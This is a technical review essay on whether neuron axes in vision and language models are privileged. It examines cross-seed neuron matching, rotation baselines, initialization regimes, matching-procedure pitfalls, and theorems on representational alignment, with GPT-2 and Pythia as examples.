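Rotated pre-activations would still be mixtures, and few of them would be active as rarely as a comma neuron. One can correct for this by counting every neuron and every mixture as active only on the share p of tokens where its value is highest. If two of them are active together on a share q of tokens, their correlation is (q − p²)/(p − p²). With p = 1 percent and q = 0.6 percent, this is 0.60. Any direction can then reach a correlation of 1 in principle, so a neuron can correlate more strongly with its partner than the mixtures do with theirs only if the neuron and its partner are active together on more tokens.

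*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a test of this kind within single networks. The test measures how well each neuron's most active image regions coincide with labelled concepts such as objects and textures, with thresholds set so that every neuron is active on the same small share of locations. Randomly rotating the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places lowered the overall interpretability. The drop was also significant for AlexNets trained on a larger set of places or on ImageNet. This was surprising at the time because earlier researchers had reported no distinction between individual high-level neurons and random combinations of them. Since the test compares each network only with a rotated version of itself, it is evidence that neurons align with human concepts, not that the same neurons recur across seeds.

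Neither of these corrections accounts for features that happen to occur together. Suppose a neuron in one seed responds to medical vocabulary, and a neuron in another responds to the style of scientific abstracts. The Pile contains many medical abstracts, so the two neurons would correlate well even though they detect different things. Testing them on other inputs, such as medical advice in plain language and abstracts about astronomy, would separate them. One can also use synthetic text to vary the two properties independently. Neurons that still match on these inputs are much more likely to have the same function.

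Gurnee and colleagues unintentionally ran a mild version of this control, because their GPT-2 models were trained on OpenWebText but compared on the Pile. They also excluded newline tokens and the beginning-of-text token, on which many neurons might agree for trivial reasons. Pythia-160M was trained on the Pile itself, yet it had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. So there is no sign that comparing models on the dataset they were trained on inflates the count, although the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

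Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, ran the control on a larger scale, with dozens of vision models. On images unlike the training data, the early layers of different networks remained closely aligned, while the later layers diverged. Some of the agreement in later layers therefore depends on the kind of images used for the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues also found that nearly all the alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before the networks reached their final accuracy. They suggest that the alignment may come more from shared input statistics and architecture than from the networks' eventual solution to the task.

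Shared input statistics could reasonably explain shared geometry, but by the symmetry argument they can't alone explain why neurons match better on their own axes than on rotated ones. A lower matching score on unfamiliar images is also ambiguous, because the networks may have lost some of their shared geometry while their axes stayed equally well aligned. Repeating the rotation baseline on each set of unfamiliar images would show whether the alignment had weakened too. If the gap between native and rotated axes closed along with the overall score, the matching neurons had probably been responding to different features that usually occur together. If the gap persisted, it would be hard to attribute the match to the choice of data.

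## Whether initialization or the matching procedure could produce the matches

Two networks can have similar neurons before training. Their initial weights differ but are drawn from the same probability distribution, and two large samples from one distribution will contain many similar values. Matches between trained networks could in principle be left over from this initial similarity. They could also come from the procedure researchers use to match neurons.

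### Similar neurons before training

Suppose a layer receives two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, so each neuron's incoming weights point in some direction in a plane. If each of two networks has 10 neurons pointing in random directions, the closest neuron in the other network is 16 degrees away on average. The pre-activations of two neurons at that angle correlate at 0.96. With 100 neurons per network, the average angle is below 2 degrees.

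Chance can also produce matches in layers with more inputs, but they are weaker. The first layer of a standard ResNet20 has 16 filters, each with 27 inputs (three by three pixels in three colours). If those inputs were independent, a random filter would have a correlation of roughly 0.34 with its best match among 16 candidates. In a network 32 times as wide, with 512 candidates, the correlation would be about 0.55.

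This probably explains why, in Brown and colleagues' comparison, untrained networks had a higher permutation-correlation than trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. The score of trained pairs hardly changed with width, but wider untrained layers should contain closer neighbours.

Wang and colleagues also found some similarity between two untrained networks, which they attribute to the common distribution of the initial weights. Their method matches groups of neurons, so the result doesn't require any two neurons to be alike. The first layer of a VGG network has 64 filters that read 27 numbers each. Sixty-four random filters almost certainly span all 27 dimensions, so before the ReLU, linear combinations of each network's filters can exactly reproduce every filter of the other.

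In the same experiment, trained and untrained networks were much less similar to each other than two untrained networks were. Training had evidently changed the layers a lot, so matches between trained networks are unlikely to be mostly left over from initialization.

An untrained pair is still a necessary control. Training can lower the raw score even as the axes align, so the comparison before and after training should use the gap between the scores on native and rotated axes.

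De Varda and colleagues did this for the residual streams of Pythia models in five sizes, comparing two seeds of each size at 29 points in training. The gap averaged 0.003 before training (95 percent confidence interval −0.001 to 0.007) and 0.014 after 143,000 steps (0.010 to 0.018). It grew in all five sizes, mostly after step 30,000. The architecture and the initial weights can account for only a small part of the final gap.

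In the four larger sizes, the raw alignment score on the native axes peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. Comparing the raw score at the peak with the score at the end would suggest that training had made the two networks' units less alike, even though the gap was slowly widening.

### How far neurons move from their starting weights

The size of the initial weights affects how much of the random starting point survives training. If the weights start out large, a wide network can fit its training data by changing them very little. Researchers call this the lazy regime. According to *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), most of the learning in this regime happens in the output weights, and the hidden neurons' incoming weights still point in arbitrary directions after training.

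If the weights start out small, the neurons have to change a lot before the network can do anything useful. This is the rich regime. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, worked out what happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Let wᵢ be the incoming weights of neuron i and aᵢ its outgoing weight. One step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by

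Δwᵢ = ε aᵢ Σₖ eₖ xₖ,

where ε is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training inputs xₖ on which the neuron is active. The number eₖ is the rate at which the loss would fall if the network's output for xₖ increased. While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, so eₖ depends only on the target. The sum is then the same for all neurons that are active on the same inputs, in any seed.

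For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0), with a target of 1, and (0, 1), with a target of 2. Under a squared-error loss, the sum for a neuron active on both inputs is proportional to (1, 2), which points at an angle of 63 degrees. Adding (1, 2) to initial weights of (0.01, 0.001) turns them from 6 degrees to 63, but adding it to initial weights of (10, 1) turns them only from 6 degrees to 15.

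Maennel and colleagues prove that with infinitesimal initial weights and learning rate, training has two phases. First the neurons gather around a limited number of directions while the loss barely changes, and then the loss falls. These directions depend on the training data but not on the number of neurons. The network ends up computing one of finitely many functions, regardless of its width.

They also trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to fit five points. With small initial weights, it usually learned the straight lines between neighbouring points, but with larger ones it learned a much more arbitrary curve. On MNIST, a training procedure that imitated the idealized theory did about as well as ordinary training when there were many examples, but clearly worse when there were few. The theory therefore describes only part of what ordinary training does.

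Later work reports similar clustering:

- *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes a network of 50 neurons. Apart from some that became inactive, all of them lined up early in training with one of two directions.
- *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found that hidden weights in the rich regime were nearly parallel or antiparallel to one another. In the lazy regime they were much further from this.
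- *Compressive Sensing* (2026) shows neurons pointing in only three directions after 3,000 steps. It adds that extending such results to networks with more than two layers seems to be "widely open", so they can't simply be applied to GPT-2.

In the lazy regime, networks trained from two seeds should match about as well as untrained networks do, and rotating the pre-activations should not make the matches worse. In the rich regime, neurons in both networks should cluster around the same directions, so they should match closely, and each network should contain many near-duplicate neurons. *When Representations Align* (2024) similarly contrasts the random features of lazy learning with the more consistent features that small initial weights produce.

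Close matches in the rich regime still don't establish a privileged basis. In a linear network, every neuron is active on every input, so the sum in the formula is the same for all of them. With one output and tiny initial weights, all the neurons line up along a single line, so every neuron in every seed carries a multiple of the same signal, and any two correlate at 1 or −1. Mixtures of these neurons are also multiples of that signal, so the absolute correlations are just as high after a rotation. Even perfect matches therefore need to be compared with a rotation baseline. In a ReLU network, groups of neurons that are active on different inputs can gather around different directions. A rotation then mixes the groups and lowers the correlations.

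It's hard to tell which regime a given network is in. For networks with one hidden layer, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) equates Xavier initialization roughly with the rich regime and Kaiming initialization roughly with the lazy one. Both are standard ways to set initial weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) points out that the relative size of the weights in different layers also matters, so a network with small weights can still be lazy. A direct test would multiply the initial weights of two seeds by several factors, train each version, and check whether the gap between native and rotated axes grows as the factor shrinks. Maennel and colleagues rescaled initial weights in this way, but they studied the functions the networks learned, not the matches between seeds.

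### Giving two networks the same early layers

To test what happens when two networks share some weights, Brown and colleagues trained one network and copied its first few blocks (groups of layers) into a second. They then froze those blocks and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights.

Two shared blocks were enough to raise the permutation-correlation significantly. This was true of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and of a vision transformer on ImageNet. The networks' layers also became more interchangeable. When Brown and colleagues fed the early activations of one network straight into the later layers of the other, the error was lower than for networks without shared blocks. (They report averages over all layers. If the average here includes the frozen blocks, which match perfectly by construction, part of the rise in permutation-correlation is automatic.)

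They had suspected that the networks' skip connections were responsible. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so a chain of them might carry the axes of the early blocks through the whole network. To test this, they removed the nonlinearity that normally follows each skip connection in ResNet20, which made the path linear. The results were largely the same, so a linear path doesn't seem to be the cause. Widening the networks by a factor of four or eight also made little difference to the permutation-correlation.

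A simpler explanation is that the later layers of both networks learn from the same inputs. When the networks share their early blocks, their third blocks receive identical features on identical axes, so they face nearly the same learning problem, whereas in two independent runs both the features and their axes differ.

On this explanation, the task and architecture allow several good bases in the later layers, and the early layers help select one. Runs that start from the same weights can therefore develop matching neurons that independent runs would not. For example, matches between two models fine-tuned from the same base model are poor evidence of independent convergence. When models are reported to have different seeds, one can compare the checkpoints saved before the first training step. If their weights are identical, the seed changed only the order of the data.

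### Lucky correlations among many candidates

Even if two networks have nothing in common, their neurons will correlate slightly on any finite set of inputs. For N independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons has a standard deviation of about 1/√N. A search through n candidates keeps the largest of these accidental correlations. If negative correlations count as matches too, its absolute value is roughly

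√(2 ln(2n) / N).

De Varda and colleagues compared models on 627 sentences. The residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 coordinates, so the formula gives 0.15 for a search over all of the sentences. (It slightly overestimates, and a more exact figure is about 0.13.)

| Independent inputs (N) | 768 candidates | 98,304 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 627 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 million | 0.002 | 0.002 |
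| 100 million | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

Sampling noise is therefore negligible in the GPT-2 studies, which used 5 million and 100 million tokens. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but even if only one in a hundred counted as an independent sample, the largest chance correlation for 100 million tokens would be about 0.005. The resemblance between random directions in a shared subspace, however, doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

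With only a few hundred inputs, the remedy is to score partners on inputs that weren't used to choose them. De Varda and colleagues chose partners on 60 percent of the sentences and scored them on a separate 20 percent.

Testing matches on separate inputs can't recover a true counterpart that the search missed, though. If the true counterpart correlates at 0.1 and an unrelated neuron happens to reach 0.15 on the first set of inputs, the search picks the unrelated neuron. Scores on new inputs can then understate how much the two networks have in common, and only more data will help.

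The two sets of sentences also need to be independent. The 627 sentences came in short passages, so neighbouring sentences were often about the same thing. De Varda and colleagues kept each passage entirely in one set for their comparisons with brain scans, but they don't describe doing this for comparisons between models. If any passages were split between the sets, the shared topic could make an accidental match look slightly more reliable than it is. This should affect rotated axes as well as native ones.

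### When several neurons can share a partner

If several neurons can match the same partner, a wide layer tends to look similar to every other layer. In Khosla and Williams's three-network example, networks X and Y score 0 against each other, but each scores a perfect 1 against Z, which contains copies of all their neurons.

The score also depends on which network the matching starts from. If it starts from Z, the score is 0.5, because only three of Z's six neurons have a counterpart in X. Requiring each neuron in the smaller network to have a different partner doesn't solve the problem either, since every neuron in X still matches its copy in Z.

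Soft matching removes the inflation, giving a score of 0.5 in either direction. De Varda and colleagues allow shared partners but average the scores from both directions. In the example this would give 0.75, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

Counts of matching neurons can be corrected similarly, by including a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. Near-duplicates, such as the beginning-of-text neurons in GPT-2, then no longer inflate the total.

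### Correlations that depend on a few extreme tokens

A Pearson correlation gives most weight to the values furthest from the mean. Suppose two neurons' activations are uncorrelated on 999 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, but both reach 30 on one other token. Their correlation over all 1,000 tokens is about 0.47. If both reach 100 on that token, the correlation is about 0.91.

De Varda and colleagues found that in most of their language models, the first token of a sentence, and sometimes a final punctuation mark or special token, had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Including these tokens inflated the results, so they excluded them. A rotation baseline isn't a dependable substitute for excluding them. Rotating the activations spreads an extreme value in one neuron over all the mixtures, which changes the baseline too, and it's hard to predict whether the gap between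 the original result and the baseline will grow or shrink.

Removing the few positions known to cause problems and checking whether the neurons still match seems better than comparing activations by rank instead of value. Ranking would also limit the influence of any single token, but a comma neuron barely activates on most tokens, and ranking would give those tiny, meaningless fluctuations as much weight as its response to commas. The neuron's large values are the ones that matter, and they occur in thousands of different contexts.

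The results can also depend on how the matching procedure treats negative correlations. De Varda and colleagues matched on absolute correlation because a residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity to distinguish positive from negative. When they used only positive correlations, the advantage of the native axes became marginal in one of two brain-scan experiments, but all their other conclusions held.

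They traced the difference to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. In its late layers, all units respond with the same sign to one shared signal. Rotated axes can respond to it with either sign, so some of them can match brain responses that the native units can't, which biases the comparison against the native axes. For neurons after a ReLU, positive correlations are the natural choice, because the ReLU makes a neuron and its reverse behave differently.

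### Choosing a threshold

Any cut-off between a match and a non-match is arbitrary, as the varying counts of universal neurons in GPT-2 show. The easiest remedy is to report results for a range of cut-offs. Wang and colleagues did this for their tolerance ε, and their curves show that the low similarity of most convolutional layers doesn't depend on a single value of ε.

For single neurons, one can plot the share that passes each correlation threshold and add a second curve for rotated neurons. One can also use the rotated neurons to set the threshold, for example at the correlation that only 1 percent of them exceed. If the axes are arbitrary, about 1 percent of the real neurons should pass too. If 5 percent pass, roughly four-fifths of those matches are in excess of what arbitrary axes would produce. The choice of 1 percent is still a convention, but it lets the match rate be compared with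 the rate expected from arbitrary axes. Two neurons that match may still have different functions, since the threshold could be a correlation of only 0.3.

### Features that one network splits over two neurons

Making the procedure stricter can cause the opposite error. Suppose network A has one neuron that is active on all commas, which make up 2 percent of the tokens. Network B has one neuron for commas in lists and another for all other commas, each active on 1 percent of the tokens. A's neuron correlates at 0.70 with each of B's neurons, but at 1 with their sum. If the baseline is 0.25, the excess is 0.45, and the comma neuron doesn't count as universal, even though network B has the same information on two of its axes. If network B had divided the commas equally among ten neurons, each correlation would be 0.31.

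One-to-one matching handles such cases especially poorly, because it pairs one of B's two comma neurons with an unrelated neuron. Soft matching does the same if the layers are the same size. If B's layer is larger, A's neuron can divide its weight between the two comma neurons, but the score averages the two correlations of 0.70 and never compares A's neuron with the sum of the two comma neurons.

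An example from Wang and colleagues shows how matching groups of neurons can avoid this. On two inputs, one network's neurons have activations x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), and the other's have y₁ = (1, 0) and y₂ = (1, 1). The first neurons match exactly, but the second have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Because x₂ = y₂ − y₁, the two networks' pairs of neurons still match perfectly as groups.

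Groups can't be arbitrarily large, however, because weighted sums over a whole layer fit equally well after a rotation. A compromise is to limit how many neurons the sum can include, much as Li and colleagues did with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. To test whether the native axes are arbitrary, one would repeat the regression after rotating one network. If they are, predicting a neuron should take about as many rotated neurons as original ones.

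De Varda and colleagues ran a related test within single models. They used regression to predict linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from all the units in a layer, and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated in a few units on the native axes than after a random rotation. The same kind of test between two seeds would count the divided comma neuron as a match, but would not count shared geometry alone.

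## What match rate each hypothesis predicts, and what a low one shows

About 1.3 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium recur across seeds. Even if the matching procedure were flawless, we would need to know how many neurons should recur if the neuron axes are privileged to judge whether that rate is low or high. Privilege alone doesn't determine that number, because it also depends on which features the networks learn and how they distribute them over neurons.

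### Four hypotheses

If the axes are arbitrary, every neuron is a random direction in its layer. Real neurons should then match across seeds as often as rotated ones do, at any threshold. The match rate may be above zero, but it should equal that of a sound baseline.

Suppose instead that the axes are privileged, all seeds learn the same features, and each neuron represents one of them. Nearly every neuron should then have a counterpart. Noise that differs between seeds lowers the correlations, but if it makes up a tenth of each neuron's variance, counterparts still correlate at 0.9.

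Superposition lowers the match rate even when the axes are privileged. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features were the last to lose their dedicated neurons as the data became sparser. Seeds trained on the same data should largely agree on which features matter most, so a minority of neurons should match closely, and they should be the same neurons in every comparison. This minority should be small if most features are rare.

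The axes may also be privileged while several different sets of neurons solve the task equally well, as with the two small networks that solve one task without sharing a neuron. If each part of a network learns one of K such sets at random, a neuron has a counterpart in any given seed with probability 1/K, so it may match in some seeds and not others. The match rate between two seeds would be 33 percent with three sets and 1 percent with a hundred.

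| Hypothesis | Share of neurons with a close match | Do the same neurons match in every seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary axes | The same as for rotated neurons | No, apart from chance resemblances |
| Privileged axes, one shared feature per neuron | Near 100% | Yes |
| Privileged axes with superposition | A minority, small if features are sparse | Yes |
| Privileged axes, several equally good solutions | Moderate for a few solutions, near zero for very many | No, it depends on the partner network |

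### A few matches are enough to reject rotation symmetry

The arbitrary-axes hypothesis is the easiest to rule out. It requires the architecture and the training process to treat all rotations of a layer alike, so a few matches that rotated neurons cannot reproduce are enough to refute it, even if most neurons have no match.

A single pair of neurons can be enough. Suppose two networks share just 50 equally strong dimensions. A random direction then correlates above 0.8 with a given neuron about once in 10¹² tries. GPT-2 medium offers nearly 10 billion pairs of neurons between two seeds, so the chance of finding even one such pair by luck is about 1 percent. With only 10 shared dimensions, however, the probability for each pair rises to about 1 in 600, and such matches would be everywhere. One therefore has to count the matches among rotated neurons instead of relying on the correlation alone.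 (For evidence of learned alignment, the rotation should come before the nonlinearity.)

The matches refute only full rotation symmetry. GPT-2 medium has 1,253 universal neurons, an average of about 52 per layer out of 4,096. Rotations that mix only the other 4,044 neurons in a layer would leave all of these matches in place. A space of n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 independent planes of rotation, which gives 8,386,560 for the whole layer and 8,174,946 for the unmatched part. By this count, about 97 percent of the possible rotations would not disturb the matches.

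The GELU acts on the unmatched neurons too, so the architecture also distinguishes their axes from rotated ones. But we can't tell from the universal neurons whether training has aligned anything with those axes. One could test this by setting the universal neurons aside, rotating the pre-activations of the rest, and searching for partners again. If the remaining weak correlations fell, the unmatched axes would also be partly shared across seeds. If they didn't, the evidence for convergence would come entirely from a few neurons per layer.

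### Different ways to reach 1.3 percent

A match rate of 1.3 percent rules out the hypothesis that every neuron represents one feature shared by all seeds. A simple model shows why the rate alone can't separate the other two hypotheses with privileged axes. Let p be the share of neurons that represent a single feature, and let q be the probability that another seed also gives that feature its own neuron. Assume that the seeds are independent and that the other neurons never match. The share of neurons that match in all four other seeds is then

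p × q⁴.

If 10 percent of neurons represent single features and each recurs with probability 0.6, the share is 0.10 × 0.6⁴, or 1.3 percent. The share is also 1.3 percent if only 1.3 percent of neurons represent single features but all of them recur. If every neuron represents a single feature but there are three equally good choices for each neuron, p is 1 and q is 1/3, so the share is 1/81, or 1.2 percent, which is almost the same.

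These cases differ in how many neurons match in some of the seeds but not all:

| p | q | Match in all four seeds | Match in one given seed | Match in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 1/3 | 1.2% | 33% | 80% |

The share in one given seed is p × q, so dividing the share in all four by the share in one gives q³. These two match rates are enough to estimate p and q.

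### What the GPT-2 seeds favour

Separate studies measured the two rates for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four seeds and found that 4.16 percent of neurons were above the threshold. Nandan and colleagues scored one seed at a time and found 5.71 percent. The ratio of 4.16 to 5.71 is 0.73, which gives a q of 0.90 and a p of about 6 percent. If q were 0.6, a single-seed rate of 5.71 percent would imply that only 1.2 percent match in all four seeds.

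This estimate of q is somewhat too high, because a neuron can fail in one seed and still have a high enough average to pass. If its excess in that seed is 0.1, its excess in the other three must average more than 0.63. In the results of Nandan and colleagues, about 42 percent of the single-seed matches exceeded 0.6. If the same share of neurons with three good matches passed, q would be about 0.80, and it would fall to roughly 0.6 only if nearly all of them passed. The studies also used different text samples and stages of training, so 0.8 to 0.9 is a rough range.

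Nobody has published a single-seed match rate for GPT-2 medium, but we can check the prediction against a gap that Gurnee and colleagues reported. On average, a neuron's best correlation differs by 0.049 between its best and worst partner networks. Suppose a close match raises a neuron's best correlation by 0.5. If every neuron represented a single feature and q were 1/3, 79 percent of neurons would match in some seeds but not others. The average gap would then be at least 0.39, about eight times the observed one.

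A p of 10 percent with a q of 0.6 is harder to exclude. About 8.4 percent of neurons would match in only some seeds, and they would contribute 0.042 to the average gap. The other neurons would then need an average gap below 0.01, which seems too small because even the universal neurons have an average gap of 0.105.

(The gap of 0.105 is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. A neuron counts as universal only if its average over the four seeds is high, which already excludes most neurons that match in one seed and not in another. The gap over all neurons doesn't have this problem.)

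A single value of q may also average over neurons that recur with different probabilities. If 4 percent of neurons always recurred and another 17 percent recurred with probability 0.1, the rates would be 5.7 percent in a given seed and 4.0 percent in all four, close to the rates for GPT-2 small. There could therefore be many single-feature neurons that seldom recur, because models trained from different seeds learn different features from a very long list of equally useful ones.

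The near-Gaussian pre-activations that Gurnee and colleagues found in most non-universal neurons, with a kurtosis of about 3, help here. A feature that is present on 1 percent of tokens, and equally strong whenever it appears, has a kurtosis of 98. For a neuron that adds up k independent features of this kind with equal weights, the kurtosis is

3 + 95/k.

Combining three rare features gives a kurtosis of about 35, and it takes 95 of them to bring it down to 4. A typical non-universal neuron is therefore unlikely to represent one rare feature, or even a few. It could represent a single property that is nearly Gaussian, but it more plausibly represents a mixture of a large number of features.

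The GPT-2 results best fit a form of superposition in which a small group of neurons recurs across almost all seeds, while the large majority mix many features. The results count strongly against the hypothesis that there are a handful of equally good sets of single-feature neurons. They don't show whether there are many equally good ways to mix features in the remaining neurons, because two different mixtures of a hundred features would hardly correlate in either case.

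### When a task forces networks to share axes

The p and q model doesn't explain why a neuron should recur at all. Yamins and Nayebi derive a minimum match rate from the number of neurons a task requires. They start from the contravariance principle, under which harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble each other more.

Their theorem about adjacent layers assumes weak alignment: at two successive layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns network A's pre-activations into network B's exactly. Each map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same place. The conclusion is strong alignment. Each used neuron in A (one that the task switches both on and off and that affects the next layer) has its own partner in B, and the partner's pre-activation, as computed from A's by the affine map, is a fixed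 multiple of A's. Neurons that switch at the same boundary count only once. The assumptions allow the map to mix A's neurons in any way, so this is a surprising result. The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU, the point at which its slope changes from 0 to 1:

1. As A's pre-activations change, its next-layer pre-activations change at a constant rate until some neuron passes through zero. The ReLU then switches that neuron on or off, and the rate jumps by the neuron's outgoing weights times the speed at which its pre-activation is changing.
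2. The affine map at the next layer can't remove this jump, because an injective linear map turns only the zero vector into zero. It can't introduce new jumps either.
3. B's next-layer pre-activations must therefore jump in exactly the same places. They can do so only where one of B's own neurons passes through zero.
4. So wherever a used neuron in A switches, a neuron in B switches too. One neuron in B must cover a continuous piece of A's boundary, because a finite number of boundaries that merely cross it could not fill that piece.
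5. Seen as functions of A's pre-activations, both neurons are affine. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so the two neurons match.

Suppose the axes of a two-neuron layer don't align because B's pre-activations are A's, z₁ and z₂, rotated by 45 degrees. B's are then (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. As z₁ rises from −2 to 2 with z₂ held at 1, A's next layer bends once, at z₁ = 0, while B's bends twice, at z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1. No affine map can turn a line with one bend at 0 into a line with bends at −1 and 1, so the networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer.

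If A's layer has d neurons, and any network of the same design needs at least m used ones there to reach A's loss, then at least m of A's neurons have partners. This gives the bound

share of aligned axes ≥ m/d.

The required number m depends on the loss. A network may need very few neurons to predict only whether the next token is a space, but thousands to get the last small improvement in predicting ordinary text.

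The proofs cover the ReLU and softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which has a similar shape but no kink. The proof for softplus therefore relies on curvature. Each neuron bends the output most where its pre-activation is zero, and the resulting ridges of curvature have to coincide in the two networks. The theorem also applies to the feed-forward part of a transformer if affine maps relate both its inputs and its outputs in the two networks. GPT-2's feed-forward layers use the GELU, which the proofs don't cover. Yamins and Nayebi expect the theorem about adjacent layers to extend directly to the GELU, but they only sketch how.

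### What the theorem implies when few neurons match

If the share of aligned axes is below m/d, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. The two main possible explanations for a low match rate are that the networks are not affinely related at both layers or that the task requires few of the layer's neurons. Neither implies that the axes are arbitrary, because the nonlinearity acts along the neuron axes in every network the theorem covers, however few of those axes match.

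If the affine relation holds, a share of 1.3 percent would mean that at most about 52 of the 4,096 neurons in a GPT-2 medium layer are necessary. This figure is only illustrative, because the theorem requires an exact multiple of the pre-activation, whereas Gurnee and colleagues counted excess correlations between activations.

Removing neurons from a trained network can show that such a small m is plausible. If the network still reaches the loss with k neurons in use, m is at most k. If performance collapses, m could still be that small, because a different setting of the weights might have worked with the same few neurons.

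Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons from one layer at a time had minor and often negligible effects on GPT-2 small. If this is right, m/d is no more than a few percent in most layers, provided we accept a slightly higher loss. The guaranteed share of matches would then be about as low as the share observed across seeds. But the result is surprising enough to need replication before anyone relies on this agreement.

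Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be "often not tiny" and perhaps moderate or high. They point out that image networks have fairly narrow layers for the range of things they classify. They also note that larger language models, trained with more data and computing power, keep reaching lower loss, which suggests that the added capacity is useful.

That argument supports a high m only if the target is the full network's own loss. Half of the neurons might achieve nearly all of the improvement, with the other half adding small gains. Larger models are also usually deeper, not just wider, while m concerns the neurons in a single layer. Finally, m depends on the best possible weights, not on the weights that training finds, so a trained network could make some use of every neuron even if a better arrangement would need far fewer.

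If m/d is high in language models, their low match rates must occur because the affine relation fails. One could test this by fitting an affine map from one GPT-2 seed to another, at the input and the output of each feed-forward layer, and measuring its error on new text. In the AlexNet-like seeds whose results Yamins and Nayebi reproduce, such maps worked fairly well before each nonlinearity, but the theorem requires an exact map.

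### How much error the guarantee can tolerate

Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version of the theorem. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which B's weights between those layers can lengthen a vector. Then

share of aligned axes ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d).

A neuron counts as aligned here if its similarity to its partner is above a chosen threshold below 1. The constant κ depends on that threshold and on the set of networks considered.

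Suppose the task requires 60 of 100 neurons, ‖W‖ is 2 and both errors are 0.5. The term in brackets is then 1.5, and its square is 2.25. If κ is 0.5, we subtract 9 neurons from the 60, which still guarantees a share of 51 percent. If κ is 0.1, we subtract 225, which is more than 60, so no share is guaranteed.

The theorem shows that κ is greater than zero but not how large it is, because the proof is by contradiction. If networks with misaligned axes could have errors arbitrarily close to zero, a sequence of them would have a limit with exactly zero error and axes that are still misaligned, which contradicts the exact theorem. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating κ, and the comparison with measurements from real networks, to future work, so their bound can't yet predict a match rate for GPT-2.

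Another of Yamins and Nayebi's results assumes an affine relation at only one late layer. If two networks agree up to an affine map there, and no earlier layer contains redundant neurons, the alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer, which they call zippering. It can fail only for a negligible fraction of all possible weights, though they acknowledge that training doesn't pick weights uniformly and might favour these exceptions.

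The approximate version of zippering loses strength with every layer. If the error at the late layer is e, the required similarity is θ, and an error can grow by a factor of up to L at each step back, then after k steps

share of aligned axes ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d).

With an error of 0.1, a required similarity of 0.9 and a layer of 4,096 neurons, the guaranteed share k layers back is 1 − L²ᵏ/4,096. If L is 2, the share is 99.9 percent one layer back, 75 percent five back and zero six back. Near-duplicate neurons, which are common in GPT-2, probably make L large, because shifting weight from one near-duplicate to another hardly changes the next layer.

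Low match rates in a deep language model are therefore compatible with all of these theorems. Varying the difficulty of the task would test the principle behind them more directly. Yamins and Nayebi cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds, even as their weights became more different. To test the principle on single neurons, one could train pairs of networks of the same width on tasks built to need 10, 20 and 40 neurons. Among pairs that an affine map relates well, the share of matching neurons should rise with the number the task needs.

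### Whether neurons are the units of representation

A low match rate doesn't weaken the claim that neuron axes are privileged, because even a few matches that rotated axes can't reproduce show that neuron axes differ from rotated ones. But it does undermine the claim that neurons are the general units of representation, which is about most neurons and most features. If that claim were true, one could describe what a layer represents by describing each of its neurons, and the list would be much the same for another seed.

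A weaker version of the hypothesis is that each network has its own list of single-feature neurons. The match rate can't refute this version, because the list could differ for every seed. The near-Gaussian pre-activations of most GPT-2 neurons are better evidence against it.

De Varda and colleagues stress that a privileged axis needn't be monosemantic (limited to a single feature) and only has to carry more information about something than a random direction does. The native axes of the residual streams they studied pass this test by a small margin, with an average alignment between models of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. But an optimized rotation aligned the models far better, so most of what they share lies off the native axes.

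They found the same pattern for interpretable features, using 16 language tasks that covered word endings, grammar and word meaning. A single rotation, fitted to all 16 tasks at once, aligned with the features about as well as rotations fitted to each task separately. But the tasks involve only 23 target variables (14 yes-or-no labels and nine ratings), while the residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 coordinates, so a rotation can point 23 axes at the targets and leave the other 745 anywhere. The result therefore shows that those features mostly lie off the native axes, but not that the models use some other complete basis.

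Neurons might become better units of analysis in larger models. Elhage and colleagues consider defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If that is right, wider layers should eventually contain more single-feature neurons, and more neurons should match across seeds. Contrary to this expectation, GPT-2 medium has wider layers than GPT-2 small but a lower match rate. But the larger model may also represent many more features, so each of its neurons could still represent as many features as a neuron in the smaller model.

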